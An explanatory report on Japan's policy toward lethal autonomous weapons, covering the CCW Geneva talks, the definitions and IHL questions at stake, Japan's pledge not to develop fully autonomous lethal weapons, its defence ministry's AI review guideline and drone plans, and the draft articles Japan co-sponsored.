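# Japan's position on lethal autonomous weapons

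## Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts or bans particular weapons. Japan takes part in those talks. It has pledged not to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, but it has not backed a treaty to forbid them. These positions are compatible because a government can have a firm view on what states should forbid and still oppose making the prohibition binding law. Distinguishing these two issues makes the disputes in Geneva easier to follow.

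A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. In practice, it consists of delegations from the CCW's parties, with other states, the Red Cross and campaign groups as observers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group replaced a series of informal meetings in 2017. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired it from 2024 to 2026. Its task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument that might be. The group spent thirty days of formal meetings on this and officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. However, the Chair had stopped the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

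### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Some weapons already in service may qualify. Aurel Sari (2026), a legal scholar, names Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun that defends ships against missiles; MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells; and the Israeli Harpy and Harop, "loitering munitions" that circle over an area until they find a target. States have argued over the wording for so long partly because a broad definition would cover weapons like these, while a narrow one would cover only far more advanced machines that nobody owns. At the group's first meeting, in 2017, the argument over how to define autonomy took up most of the five days, according to the Danish Institute for International Studies in *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*.

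The most common definition of a fully autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 directive of the US Defense Department, as the US Air University's *So just what is a killer robot* recounts. It is based only on function, and covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. Other states, including Britain, reserved the term for machines with human-level cognition, and a third group wanted no definition at all, as the Congressional Research Service (2021) recorded. In 2024 the GGE was still considering two rival definitions. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, gives both in its *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 2*. The broader definition covered any weapon that can select and engage a target "without human intervention", and it drew more support. The narrower one covered only fully autonomous unmanned devices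 that carry out their missions "without any involvement of the operator", a phrase close to the wording of Japan's pledge. The two differ widely, because an operator who launches a munition and tells it what to look for has clearly been involved, even if nobody intervenes when it selects a target.

The working characterisation in the September 2026 report is close to the broader formula. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the main sentence from paragraph 25 of the report. A lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly effect and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

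The words "capable of" strongly affect which weapons the paragraph covers. Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the session, he explained that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. On that reading, a gun with a lethal automatic mode would seem to count even if its crew nearly always fires it by hand.

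The Chair also explained that a formation is a "specific group of targets" if the personnel who plan or carry out an attack have themselves identified it. If they have only named a class of targets, and the machine determines which objects within that class to attack, the weapon remains inside the characterisation. For example, officers who spot a column of six armoured vehicles on a road and send munitions against it have chosen a specific group. If they instead send the munitions to hunt for any armoured vehicle in a valley, software chooses the targets and the weapon is a LAWS. This distinction is harder to apply in war, because a column can scatter or mix with other traffic, and something then has to work out again which vehicles belong to it. The Chair's explanation leaves that case open.

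Sari also questions the newer phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that only assists a weapon. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The Chair held that the new phrase has the same meaning. Sari doubts this because, in a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, in combinations that nobody can list beforehand. Read literally, the new phrase could make many sensors and computers parts of a weapon.

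The group's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons does not cover software that only advises people. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision program that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise noted that the group's earlier draft would not have covered the AI systems that Israel has reportedly used to inform its targeting in Gaza. The characterisation is also provisional, because a sub-paragraph leaves room for future understandings.

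### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon, and no one in the Geneva talks argues that autonomous weapons are exempt. Three of its duties come up constantly. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian property. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precaution* requires them to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less dangerous weapon or time, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

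A commander might send a munition to destroy any artillery piece it finds in a district over the next six hours. Its sensors have to tell a gun from a piece of farm machinery, a technical problem that may be soluble. Proportionality is harder because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and both can change during the attack. A family that was nowhere near the gun in the first hour may be sheltering beside it in the fifth. Legal duties fall on states and people, not machines, so the commander must have foreseen enough at the start or keep some means of stopping the attack. This reasoning underlies the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the December draft that developed into the final report. It sets out limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, together with a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

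Delegations agree that people must keep some control, but disagree about how much the law requires. The final report requires "control and human judgement" for compliance with the law. In the session where the Chair explained paragraph 25, Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read these words as requiring constant direct control at every phase of use. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods.

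Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this review itself, and no international body checks the result. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily. Article 36 does not bind states outside the Protocol. Türkiye, which is one of them, said it would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations. The breadth of the 2026 characterisation also affects these reviews. Sari points out that if a sensor network counts as part of a weapon system, it may need a review of its own.

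### Protocols, consensus and votes

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980. It contains general provisions, and five separate protocols set the rules on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and may decline the others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore bind only the states that chose to join it, and a military power could allow its adoption without joining.

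It is difficult to pass a text in the CCW because it decides by consensus, so a proposal succeeds only if no participating state objects. Human Rights Watch reports that by September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a vote but not to overcome a single objection under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes one such objection in November 2026, when Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

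Consensus also weakens a text before anybody blocks it. According to Human Rights Watch, delegations removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the September report before adopting it, largely at the insistence of Russia and the United States. Austria complained at a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch defended the method at the same meeting, arguing that the CCW lets states with different security outlooks and technical means deal with one another directly. His argument has some merit, since neither Russia nor the United States objected to the final report, and a stricter document without the states most likely to field such weapons would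 constrain them very little. But it supports consensus only as long as the talks produce results, and after more than a decade they have produced no binding rule.

In the UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, every member state has one vote, and a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of the rest. These resolutions are recommendations and create no treaty duties, even for the states that vote for them. Resolution 80/57 of December 2025, for example, reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, including autonomous ones, that cannot comply with IHL, but that duty comes from existing law. Resolutions still have practical effects, and one led to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), in which the Secretary-General gathered states' views. The Assembly can also vote to open treaty negotiations outside the CCW, as it did for the 2017 treaty that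 bans nuclear weapons, though such a treaty binds only the states that join.

### What to forbid, and in what form

Many states favour a two-tier approach, in which future rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland made "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" one of its tests for the final draft (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, transcript, 2026). The December draft took this approach. Its first tier prohibited the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or for any other reason cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Its second tier set limits, such as those on area and duration.

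Parties that agree on two tiers can still disagree widely about what the first should prohibit. The prohibitions in the December draft covered weapons whose use IHL already rules out. In its working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for a rule that would limit the others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That rule would exclude a house or bridge that becomes a target because of its use. Both the ban and the rule would be new law. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL.

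Legal form is a separate choice. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options that delegations have put forward, which range from no further legal measures to a treaty. Russia thinks no further legal measures are necessary. At the meeting where Austria complained, the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and argued that such weapons could serve the aims of IHL. States could also clarify how existing law applies and share good practices, for example on testing or legal reviews, or they could issue a political declaration or a code of conduct. A government that breaks a promise of this kind damages its reputation and faces awkward questions, but it has not broken a treaty. Only a protocol or another treaty would be legally binding, creating new duties for the states that join and letting them hold each other responsible for a breach.

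Some see these options as successive stages towards a binding agreement. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has considered a text proposing a non-binding code of conduct to guide the negotiators of an eventual convention. Türkiye, by contrast, told the GGE that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

Much of the drafting in Geneva concerns small differences in wording, because a rule can have the same content whether or not it is in a treaty. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL. In den Bosch explained in September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty. But "should" might make existing obligations look optional, so he removed the paragraph.

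Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations founded in 2012, campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the GGE that it wants a broad characterisation of these weapons, so that prohibitions and positive obligations can together keep "meaningful human control in the use of force". The draft listed tests, training and reviews that states should carry out "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked the group to delete that phrase because it wanted the same measures to be legally binding.

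## What Japan has promised not to develop

On 13 May 2014, Ambassador Toshio Sano told the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva, that Japan would not develop "fully autonomous" weapons systems, though it would continue to research non-lethal autonomous technology for defence (Akimoto, 2019, *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)*). This appears to be the earliest version of a pledge Japan has maintained since.

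Ministers repeated the pledge in the Diet, Japan's parliament, but varied the wording. In December 2017 Masahisa Sato, the state minister for foreign affairs, said Japan did not intend to develop "fully autonomous weapons". Two months later Defence Minister Itsunori Onodera said the ministry had no plans to develop LAWS, and pointed out that states had not agreed on a definition. In March 2018 Foreign Minister Taro Kono ruled out "completely autonomous weapons that are out of human control". These phrases may differ in scope, since a weapon that selects and engages targets on its own while a crew stands by to stop it could arguably be called "fully autonomous" but not "out of human control".

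On 25 March 2019 Ambassador Nobushige Takamizawa told the GGE that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to do so. He also spoke of the "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, such as saving labour and reducing collateral damage, according to the Associated Press' *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019). Sano had made the pledge five years earlier while discussing research on non-lethal technology.

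Japan gives the fullest version of its promise in *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (24 May 2024), which answered the Secretary-General's request for states' views. In it, Japan says it has no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement".

### The clauses of the May 2024 paper

The paper starts by describing the weapons under discussion in the talks as those that, once activated, need no further intervention by an operator. Japan took this description from draft articles it had co-sponsored in 2023. The class is broad, and Japan does not propose to ban all such weapons or rule out developing some of them.

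Japan's pledge covers only weapons that operate "completely without human involvement". This is a much smaller group than weapons that need no human involvement after activation, since people can be involved before then. Japan does not draw the line by degree of autonomy alone because, it says, autonomy is a spectrum, technology keeps changing, and such a definition would make it hard to sort weapons into prohibited and restricted ones. This is in some tension with the pledge, since "completely without human involvement" is itself the far end of that spectrum. Japan partly resolves the tension by bringing in human judgement and the chain of command, which depend on how a force organises its use of a weapon as well as on the machine.

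In its paper, Japan lists two groups of weapons whose development and use "must not be permitted internationally". The first is weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), and existing law already rules these out. The second is the weapons Japan has pledged not to develop, but the paper adds that they lack "an appropriate level of human judgment" and that nobody can operate them within a responsible chain of command. Japan concedes in the same paper that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement. A ban on the second group would therefore go somewhat further than current law, and it is Japan's main contribution to the question of what to forbid.

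In the longer description, the phrases about judgement and command may only explain what "without human involvement" means, or they may be extra conditions a weapon must meet before Japan would forbid it. The official Japanese text reads more like an explanation. It appears in *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), a summary by Japan's disarmament delegation in Geneva (軍縮会議日本政府代表部), and describes fully autonomous lethal systems that human involvement "does not reach". This is perhaps a little wider than the English, because a weapon could pass out of human reach after a person has launched it.

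Japan wants restrictions on other autonomous weapons. These include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. Japan also wants commanders to have enough information about a weapon to use it as they intend.

News reports have sometimes failed to distinguish the broad class from the narrow one. Arab News' *Japan renounces lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a story from the Japanese agency Jiji, reported that, in Japan's view, the development and use of autonomous weapons systems must not be permitted. Japan had said this only about the two groups above.

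Japan has said that it does not intend to develop these weapons, but its pledge does not cover buying them. If Japan bought such a weapon and used it, it would not break the pledge as written, but it would contradict its own view that nobody should be allowed to use one.

### Could the pledge lapse?

Japan gives two main reasons for the pledge. Without human involvement, a weapon may not operate as its users intended and may cause unexpected harm to civilians. It may also be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for the result. Japan adds that IHL places duties on the parties to a conflict, not on machines, so there has to be a person who can answer for an attack.

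Japan then says that, "at least in the present moment", lethal weapons without human involvement "have not necessarily reached a stage of ensuring compliance with IHL". This wording leaves Japan room to change its view later.

Better technology would weaken some of Japan's reasons more than others. The argument from unintended harm would weaken if machines came to make fewer mistakes than soldiers do. It could even become an argument for such weapons, since Japan already says that weapons with some autonomous functions reduce human error. The argument from responsibility depends less on how well the technology works. Even if a future system almost never mistook a bus for a troop carrier, it might do so once without anyone having ordered the attack, and investigators would then have no commander to question about what he knew and why he went ahead. To develop such a system, Japan would have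 to abandon this argument or find a substitute for the commander, for instance by making a minister legally answerable for everything the system does.

The phrase "at least in the present moment" does not make the whole pledge temporary. Japan seems more likely to change how it interprets the pledge than to abandon it. It says that what counts as "meaningful" human involvement may vary with the weapon, the circumstances and "future technological advances", so the government could keep the pledge's wording while accepting less and less involvement as enough.

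Japan's defence ministry has said it may revise the policy. Its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) describes the rule that implements the pledge as reflecting Japan's "current policy stance", and says the ministry will consider changes if international discussions produce new ideas that Japan thinks it should adopt. Those changes could make the rule looser or stricter.

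### What kind of commitment it is

The pledge is a statement of intent and not part of any treaty. Public statements can still occasionally bind a state under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looked for an intention to be bound, and Japan's phrase "does not intend to develop" describes a plan without committing Japan to it.

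Government answers in the Diet do not make Japan's promise much firmer. The answers from 2015 to 2019 that Akimoto collected are statements of intention or of present plans. The only one that refers to law came from Tatsuo Fukuda, then parliamentary vice-minister of defence, who told a committee in March 2018 that Japan would not develop weapons "which are prohibited by domestic and international laws". That covers fully autonomous weapons only if a law already prohibits them.

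The ministry's guideline suggests that no Japanese statute bans lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. It requires projects to comply with international and domestic law, and it rules out such weapons under a separate requirement, which the ministry calls a matter of policy. If a statute already banned them, the legal requirement would cover them and the policy requirement would be largely redundant.

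A future cabinet could therefore drop the pledge without amending a law or leaving a treaty, but doing so would hurt it politically. Akimoto found that legislators from both the ruling and opposition parties opposed creating LAWS, and a reversal would contradict more than a decade of statements by ministers and ambassadors.

### Three weapons

The government does not apply its wording to particular weapons in the paper. The three readings that follow are interpretation, not Japanese policy.

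Japan's pledge almost certainly does not cover a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode. The crew switches this mode on when they expect missiles, and the gun then detects, selects and fires at incoming objects faster than a person could approve each shot. But the captain decides when to use the mode, sailors watch the display and can shut the gun down, and everyone involved is in a chain of command. The gun does belong to the broad class of weapons that the talks are about, at least if it can fire with deadly effect. Japan's proposed restrictions would still apply to it.

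A drone that an operator sends to attack any vehicle of a given type, within a set area and time, is harder to classify. The operator never sees the particular vehicle that the drone hits, but has chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, which are the limits Japan proposes for autonomous weapons that remain lawful. The drone is therefore probably outside the pledge too, though it is less clear whether the operator exercises an "appropriate level of human judgment". That is easier to argue for an hour over a stretch of desert road where the operator has just seen a tank column than for three days over a district full of civilian traffic, because the operator knows very little at launch about what the drone will meet on the third day. Japan sets no figure for either area or time, so the text does not establish how large an area or how long a period would leave too little human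 judgment.

Japan has promised not to develop, for example, a system that watches a border, concludes that an attack has begun, picks targets and launches missiles at them without an order from any commander. It says that no other state should develop one either. People would still have designed such a system and turned it on, and Japan holds that states should consider human involvement throughout a weapon's life, including its design. But if design alone counted as involvement, the pledge would cover no weapon, since people design all of them. The references to judgement and command rule out that reading. They would be less effective against a government that argued that the minister who activated the system years earlier was its commander.

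On these readings, the pledge excludes the last weapon and leaves room for the other two. Akimoto recounts that in 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a broader ban, covering both weapons that attack with no human input and those that attack under the supervision of an operator who can override them. The ship's gun would seem to fall under that ban. Japan argues that autonomous functions can reduce error, save manpower and improve compliance with IHL as long as people remain involved. This is a fair reason to keep the gun, which has a narrow task and a crew beside it. It does not settle the case of the drone, because by its third day people are only slightly involved.

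### How the defence ministry applies the pledge

The June 2025 guideline turned the pledge into a test for research projects. Gen Nakatani, then defence minister, announced it on 6 June and said the ministry wanted to use AI as it adapted to new ways of warfare and a rapidly declining population (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025).

Officials first classify the equipment. If the AI's output does not affect any function with destructive capability, as with a program that predicts when an engine needs repair, the project is low-risk and the office running it does its own assessment. Any other project goes to a legal and policy review before it starts. Reviewers, including legal experts, examine the planned functions and how the forces expect to use the equipment. They ask whether the concept allows for distinction, proportionality and precaution,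 and then whether it complies with the pledge. If the answer to either question is no, the ministry cancels the project.

A project that passes becomes "high-risk" and goes through a technical review. Ministry staff with knowledge of AI check the prototype against seven requirements, including reliability, safety, clear human responsibility and safeguards against excessive reliance on the system. They repeat the check at milestones such as design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation, and consult outside experts if needed.

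The questions in the legal and policy review are stricter than the pledge in one respect. Reviewers must ask whether the concept both allows an appropriate level of human judgement to intervene and ensures operation within a responsible chain of command. A weapon with a commander but no room for human judgement would fail the review, however one reads the ambiguous sentence in the 2024 paper.

The guideline is limited in other ways. It defines AI as machine learning, so even a fully autonomous gun would not be reviewed if it followed fixed rules and had learned nothing from data. It covers research and development, mainly of prototypes, but not the purchase of finished weapons. For projects that had already begun, the ministry promised only to consider "individual responses". 防衛省's *責任あるAI適用ガイドライン策定の意義* (2025), the ministry's overview, lists research on AI for drones that started in fiscal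 2022 and on an unmanned combat-support vessel that started in fiscal 2024.

The Japan Times also identified a key weakness in the ministry's reviews, which is that the officials who screen the projects work for the ministry that wants the equipment. It added that the reviews depend on companies' willingness to disclose AI data. In a technical review, for example, officials who cannot see how a contractor trained its target-recognition software will struggle to judge whether a human operator could predict its mistakes.

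### Drones and the 2026 policy

Japan is meanwhile buying unmanned weapons on a new scale. The Ministry of Defense's *防衛力の変革の方向性②／同志国との連携* (March 2026) lists 100.1 billion yen for unmanned systems in the draft budget for fiscal 2026. Their tasks include targeting and attack, and some will form a layered coastal defence called SHIELD, which the ministry plans to build during fiscal 2027. AI and unmanned equipment are the first two of nine priorities in the ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度概算要求の概要* (2026).

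A much larger plan was in draft in September. The news agency Kyodo reported that the government intended to buy more than 50,000 unmanned systems, according to 新浪军事's *日本拟修改安保三文件强调AI运用* (2026). *“温水煮青蛙” 日本渐进式布局军用AI暗藏多重风险* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻, put the total at about 52,000 systems in fiscal 2027 to 2031, including about 10,000 long-range drones for attacking ground targets and 1,300 for attacking ships. The broadcaster is openly hostile to Japanese rearmament, and the figures come from a draft. They also don't show whether the systems would be autonomous, since a pilot can steer an attack drone by radio all the way to its target.

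A shortage of soldiers and the need to keep pace with American forces both make the pledge harder to keep. The government wants unmanned systems partly because it cannot recruit enough soldiers, and a short-staffed force will be tempted to give each operator more drones and less time for each decision. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that a ministry official, after studying how American forces used AI to select targets in the fighting with Iran, warned that cooperation with the United States would be difficult if Japan's forces could not keep up. The ministry concluded that it should make maximum use of AI while maintaining human involvement.

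The Japanese Communist Party has objected to the planned purchases of military AI. According to 央视新闻, its lawmaker Mikishi Daimon argued that an AI system might carry out a pre-emptive attack because Japan's principle of an exclusively defensive posture would not constrain the system itself. His criticism points to a limit of the pledge, which covers weapons that operate without human involvement. Software that recommends an attack to an officer falls outside it, even if the officer accepts every recommendation within seconds.

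The government answers such worries by saying that people remain in command. On 27 November 2026 the Defense Ministry published its *Defense AI Vision*, which revises its 2024 AI policy. The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026) describes the new wording on oversight as stronger. The older policy required that "human involvement must be ensured", while the new one makes it a principle that "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility". The ministry also tells staff not to accept AI recommendations blindly and plans training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026) reports that the document restates, in almost the same words as in 2024, that Japan has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons.

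Elsewhere in the Vision, however, the ministry wants to give people a different role, according to 日本時事新聞. Instead of only checking what an AI system produces, they would set its purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to the use and the risk, and intervene when necessary. This could be better oversight than having a tired officer approve one request after another, but it could also mean that nobody approves individual attacks. Either arrangement would satisfy the pledge as Japan has worded it. The ministry also intends to look for ways to continue missions when communications fail, which raises the question of whether an attack drone should carry on without its operator. The ministry has not yet decided in which missions, and at what stage, people will supervise and be able to intervene, and has left this to an implementation plan.

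## Japan's proposals and conduct in Geneva

Japan submitted a working paper, *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), three days before Ambassador Takamizawa repeated the pledge to the GGE in March 2019. In it, Japan called for an "outcome document" that would record existing agreement among states without ruling out further efforts. Japan also offered to work with France and Germany, which had proposed a political declaration.

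Japan called rules on fully autonomous lethal weapons without meaningful human control "intrinsically desirable", but thought it "difficult to formulate a legally-binding instrument on LAWS immediately as an effective framework". States had not yet agreed on what "autonomous" and "lethal" meant, or on what form human control should take. Japan did not reject a treaty, and expected the right kind of framework to become clear once states had settled the scope and content of the rules.

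Settling the content first is reasonable, since a government can hardly bind itself to a ban on something nobody has defined. But in a body that works by consensus, this order lets any state delay the question of legal form by disputing a definition. Pakistan argued against this order at the GGE in August 2026, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that no arms control instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and that states refine such descriptions as they negotiate.

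In 2019 Japan favoured rules covering only lethal, fully autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and suggested concentrating on those "designed to directly kill human beings". It feared that states would evade broader rules to protect their own security. It wanted highly automated weapons already in service to remain unrestricted because, in its view, their designers had ensured human control. Japan acknowledged the danger that a government with fewer of its own soldiers at risk might go to war more readily. It also proposed that states use the CCW's annual reports to describe how they carry out Article 36 weapons reviews. The GGE later rejected a test based on design, so its 2026 characterisation is wider than the one Japan first suggested.

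### The 2021 Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. When the sixth ended on 17 December 2021, The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had "blocked any advancement" towards legally binding measures. This is a stronger charge than saying that Japan failed to support a treaty, because to block a decision in the CCW, a state has to object to it or at least make clear that it would.

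The available record neither confirms nor refutes the charge. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists Japan among the speakers on 13 and 14 December, but not among those who made concluding remarks on the 17th. The list does not include the texts of the statements or cover the negotiations over the wording of the outcome, where an objection would most likely have come. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that Japan also spoke many times at the GGE's meeting earlier that month, but it too gives only the speakers' names.

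Ambassador Ichiro Ogasawara gave Japan's own account in March 2022, in *Statement delivered by Ambassador Ichiro OGASAWARA of Japan* (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, 2022). He acknowledged differences on key issues in 2021 but saw progress in the conference's final document, which for the first time included criteria under which a weapon "must not be used". The newspaper had reported that the conference ended without progress. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if Ogasawara was talking about what states should forbid, and the newspaper about whether the prohibition would be binding. On legal form, the conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example, but the conference did not instruct it to negotiate a new one.

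Ogasawara promoted an alternative, the "Principles and Good Practices" that Japan had proposed with Australia, Canada, South Korea, Britain and the United States. He argued that they were compatible with the aims of "pro-regulation countries" and would be a useful reference if negotiations on a binding instrument ever began. He said that some countries wanted more ambitious results, but that the group should go "one step at a time".

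By early 2022 Japan was offering a more modest alternative rather than calling for treaty negotiations. This is not evidence that it vetoed negotiations in December. The alternative may still have made a treaty less likely, because governments that opposed one could take part constructively without accepting new obligations. Ogasawara's remark about its use in later negotiations suggests that Japan, at least, did not intend it as a permanent substitute for a treaty.

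### The draft articles of 2023

A year later, in March 2023, Japan and the same five partners submitted a much more detailed proposal, the seven *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Poland and the three Baltic states among the sponsors of the articles when they were resubmitted in 2024. Czechia had joined by 2025, bringing the number of sponsors to eleven, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

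Article 1 contains the prohibitions. It first restates the prohibitions in existing IHL, such as the one on inherently indiscriminate weapons. To prevent states from developing weapons that could never comply, the sponsors then list what nobody may design an autonomous weapon to do:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- conduct engagements that would "invariably" cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
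- conduct engagements for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

The word "invariably" makes the prohibition narrow. It would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in crowded towns but not in open desert, and commanders would be responsible for keeping that weapon out of towns. However, the article also requires developers to make it possible to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as distinction and proportionality require.

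The last prohibition comes closest to Japan's pledge, but it concerns responsibility, not involvement. If a state built a missile system that responded to attacks without anyone's order, the system might satisfy this prohibition as long as a law made a particular general answerable for whatever it did. Under the position Japan took in its own paper of May 2024, no state should develop such a system. Japan therefore asked for a stricter ban in its own paper than in the joint text, which it continued to sponsor.

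The articles also do not ban weapons that attack people. They would allow a sentry gun that picked out and shot enemy soldiers by itself if it met the other conditions, whereas the ICRC wants to prohibit such a weapon. Japan called meaningful human control indispensable in 2019, but the phrase appears in none of the seven articles. It may have been unacceptable to the United States, which was still refusing the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

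The proposal lists limits on targets, duration, area and scale among the precautions that developers should consider, but sets no maximum for any of them. Examples include measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" how long a weapon operates and over what area, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or deactivate itself. A defence ministry could consider a six-hour limit for a loitering munition, decide that patrols at sea need two days, and still comply with this provision. It would be in breach only if nobody could then anticipate and control the weapon's effects as the law requires.

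Articles 2 to 5 cover the use of autonomous weapons. A soldier may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether this is lawful can depend on how well the functions are likely to perform, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. In judging proportionality, commanders should consider, among other things, which civilians may be in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets it is likely to encounter there, and how well it recognises them. They may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution, for example if it would hit a rocket launcher more precisely than an artillery barrage would. Japan had argued in 2019 that autonomy could reduce civilian harm in this way.

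Under Article 6, states should ensure accountability by deploying these weapons only within a wider system for applying IHL. Forces need training in the law, a responsible chain of human command and control, and procedures for reporting and investigating possible violations. Domestic law must allow the state to hold its personnel to account. Operators should have controls they can readily understand and rules of engagement that restrict how they use the weapon. After a possible violation, these measures would give investigators an incident report, a commander to question and written orders to compare with what happened, though each state would investigate its own forces.

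Under Article 7, the draft articles clarify existing IHL and specify measures to satisfy it, but they "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Although the text looks like a treaty and often uses "must", a state that ignored it would break the law only where IHL already bound it. Japan had said in 2019 that a binding instrument was too difficult for the moment, and the detailed rules it now supported would add no legal duties.

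### The draft text and Brazil's list

From 2024 the GGE worked on the Chair's rolling text, and the dispute shifted to whether that text was ready for negotiations. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and invited all CCW parties to join them, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

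Japan was more reserved. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the parties' annual meeting that November lasted only 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. Japan still put its views on record in a *Working paper* (2025), saying that substantial discussions on the rolling text were progressing and promising to spare no effort in forming "effective rules" before the 2026 Review Conference. It did not mention negotiations or say whether the rules should be binding. In 2024 Japan had told the UN that it wanted effective rules and not legally binding ones, a preference the 2025 paper neither repeats nor withdraws.

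Varella reports that support for negotiations rose from over 40 states to over 70 during the GGE's session in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. When the GGE opened the final session of its 2024–2026 mandate on 31 August, Brazil again spoke for a group of states that considered the text a basis for negotiations on an instrument within the CCW. The automatic United Nations transcript lists 39 CCW parties in the group, including Brazil, and two observers, Nigeria and Thailand, but not Japan.

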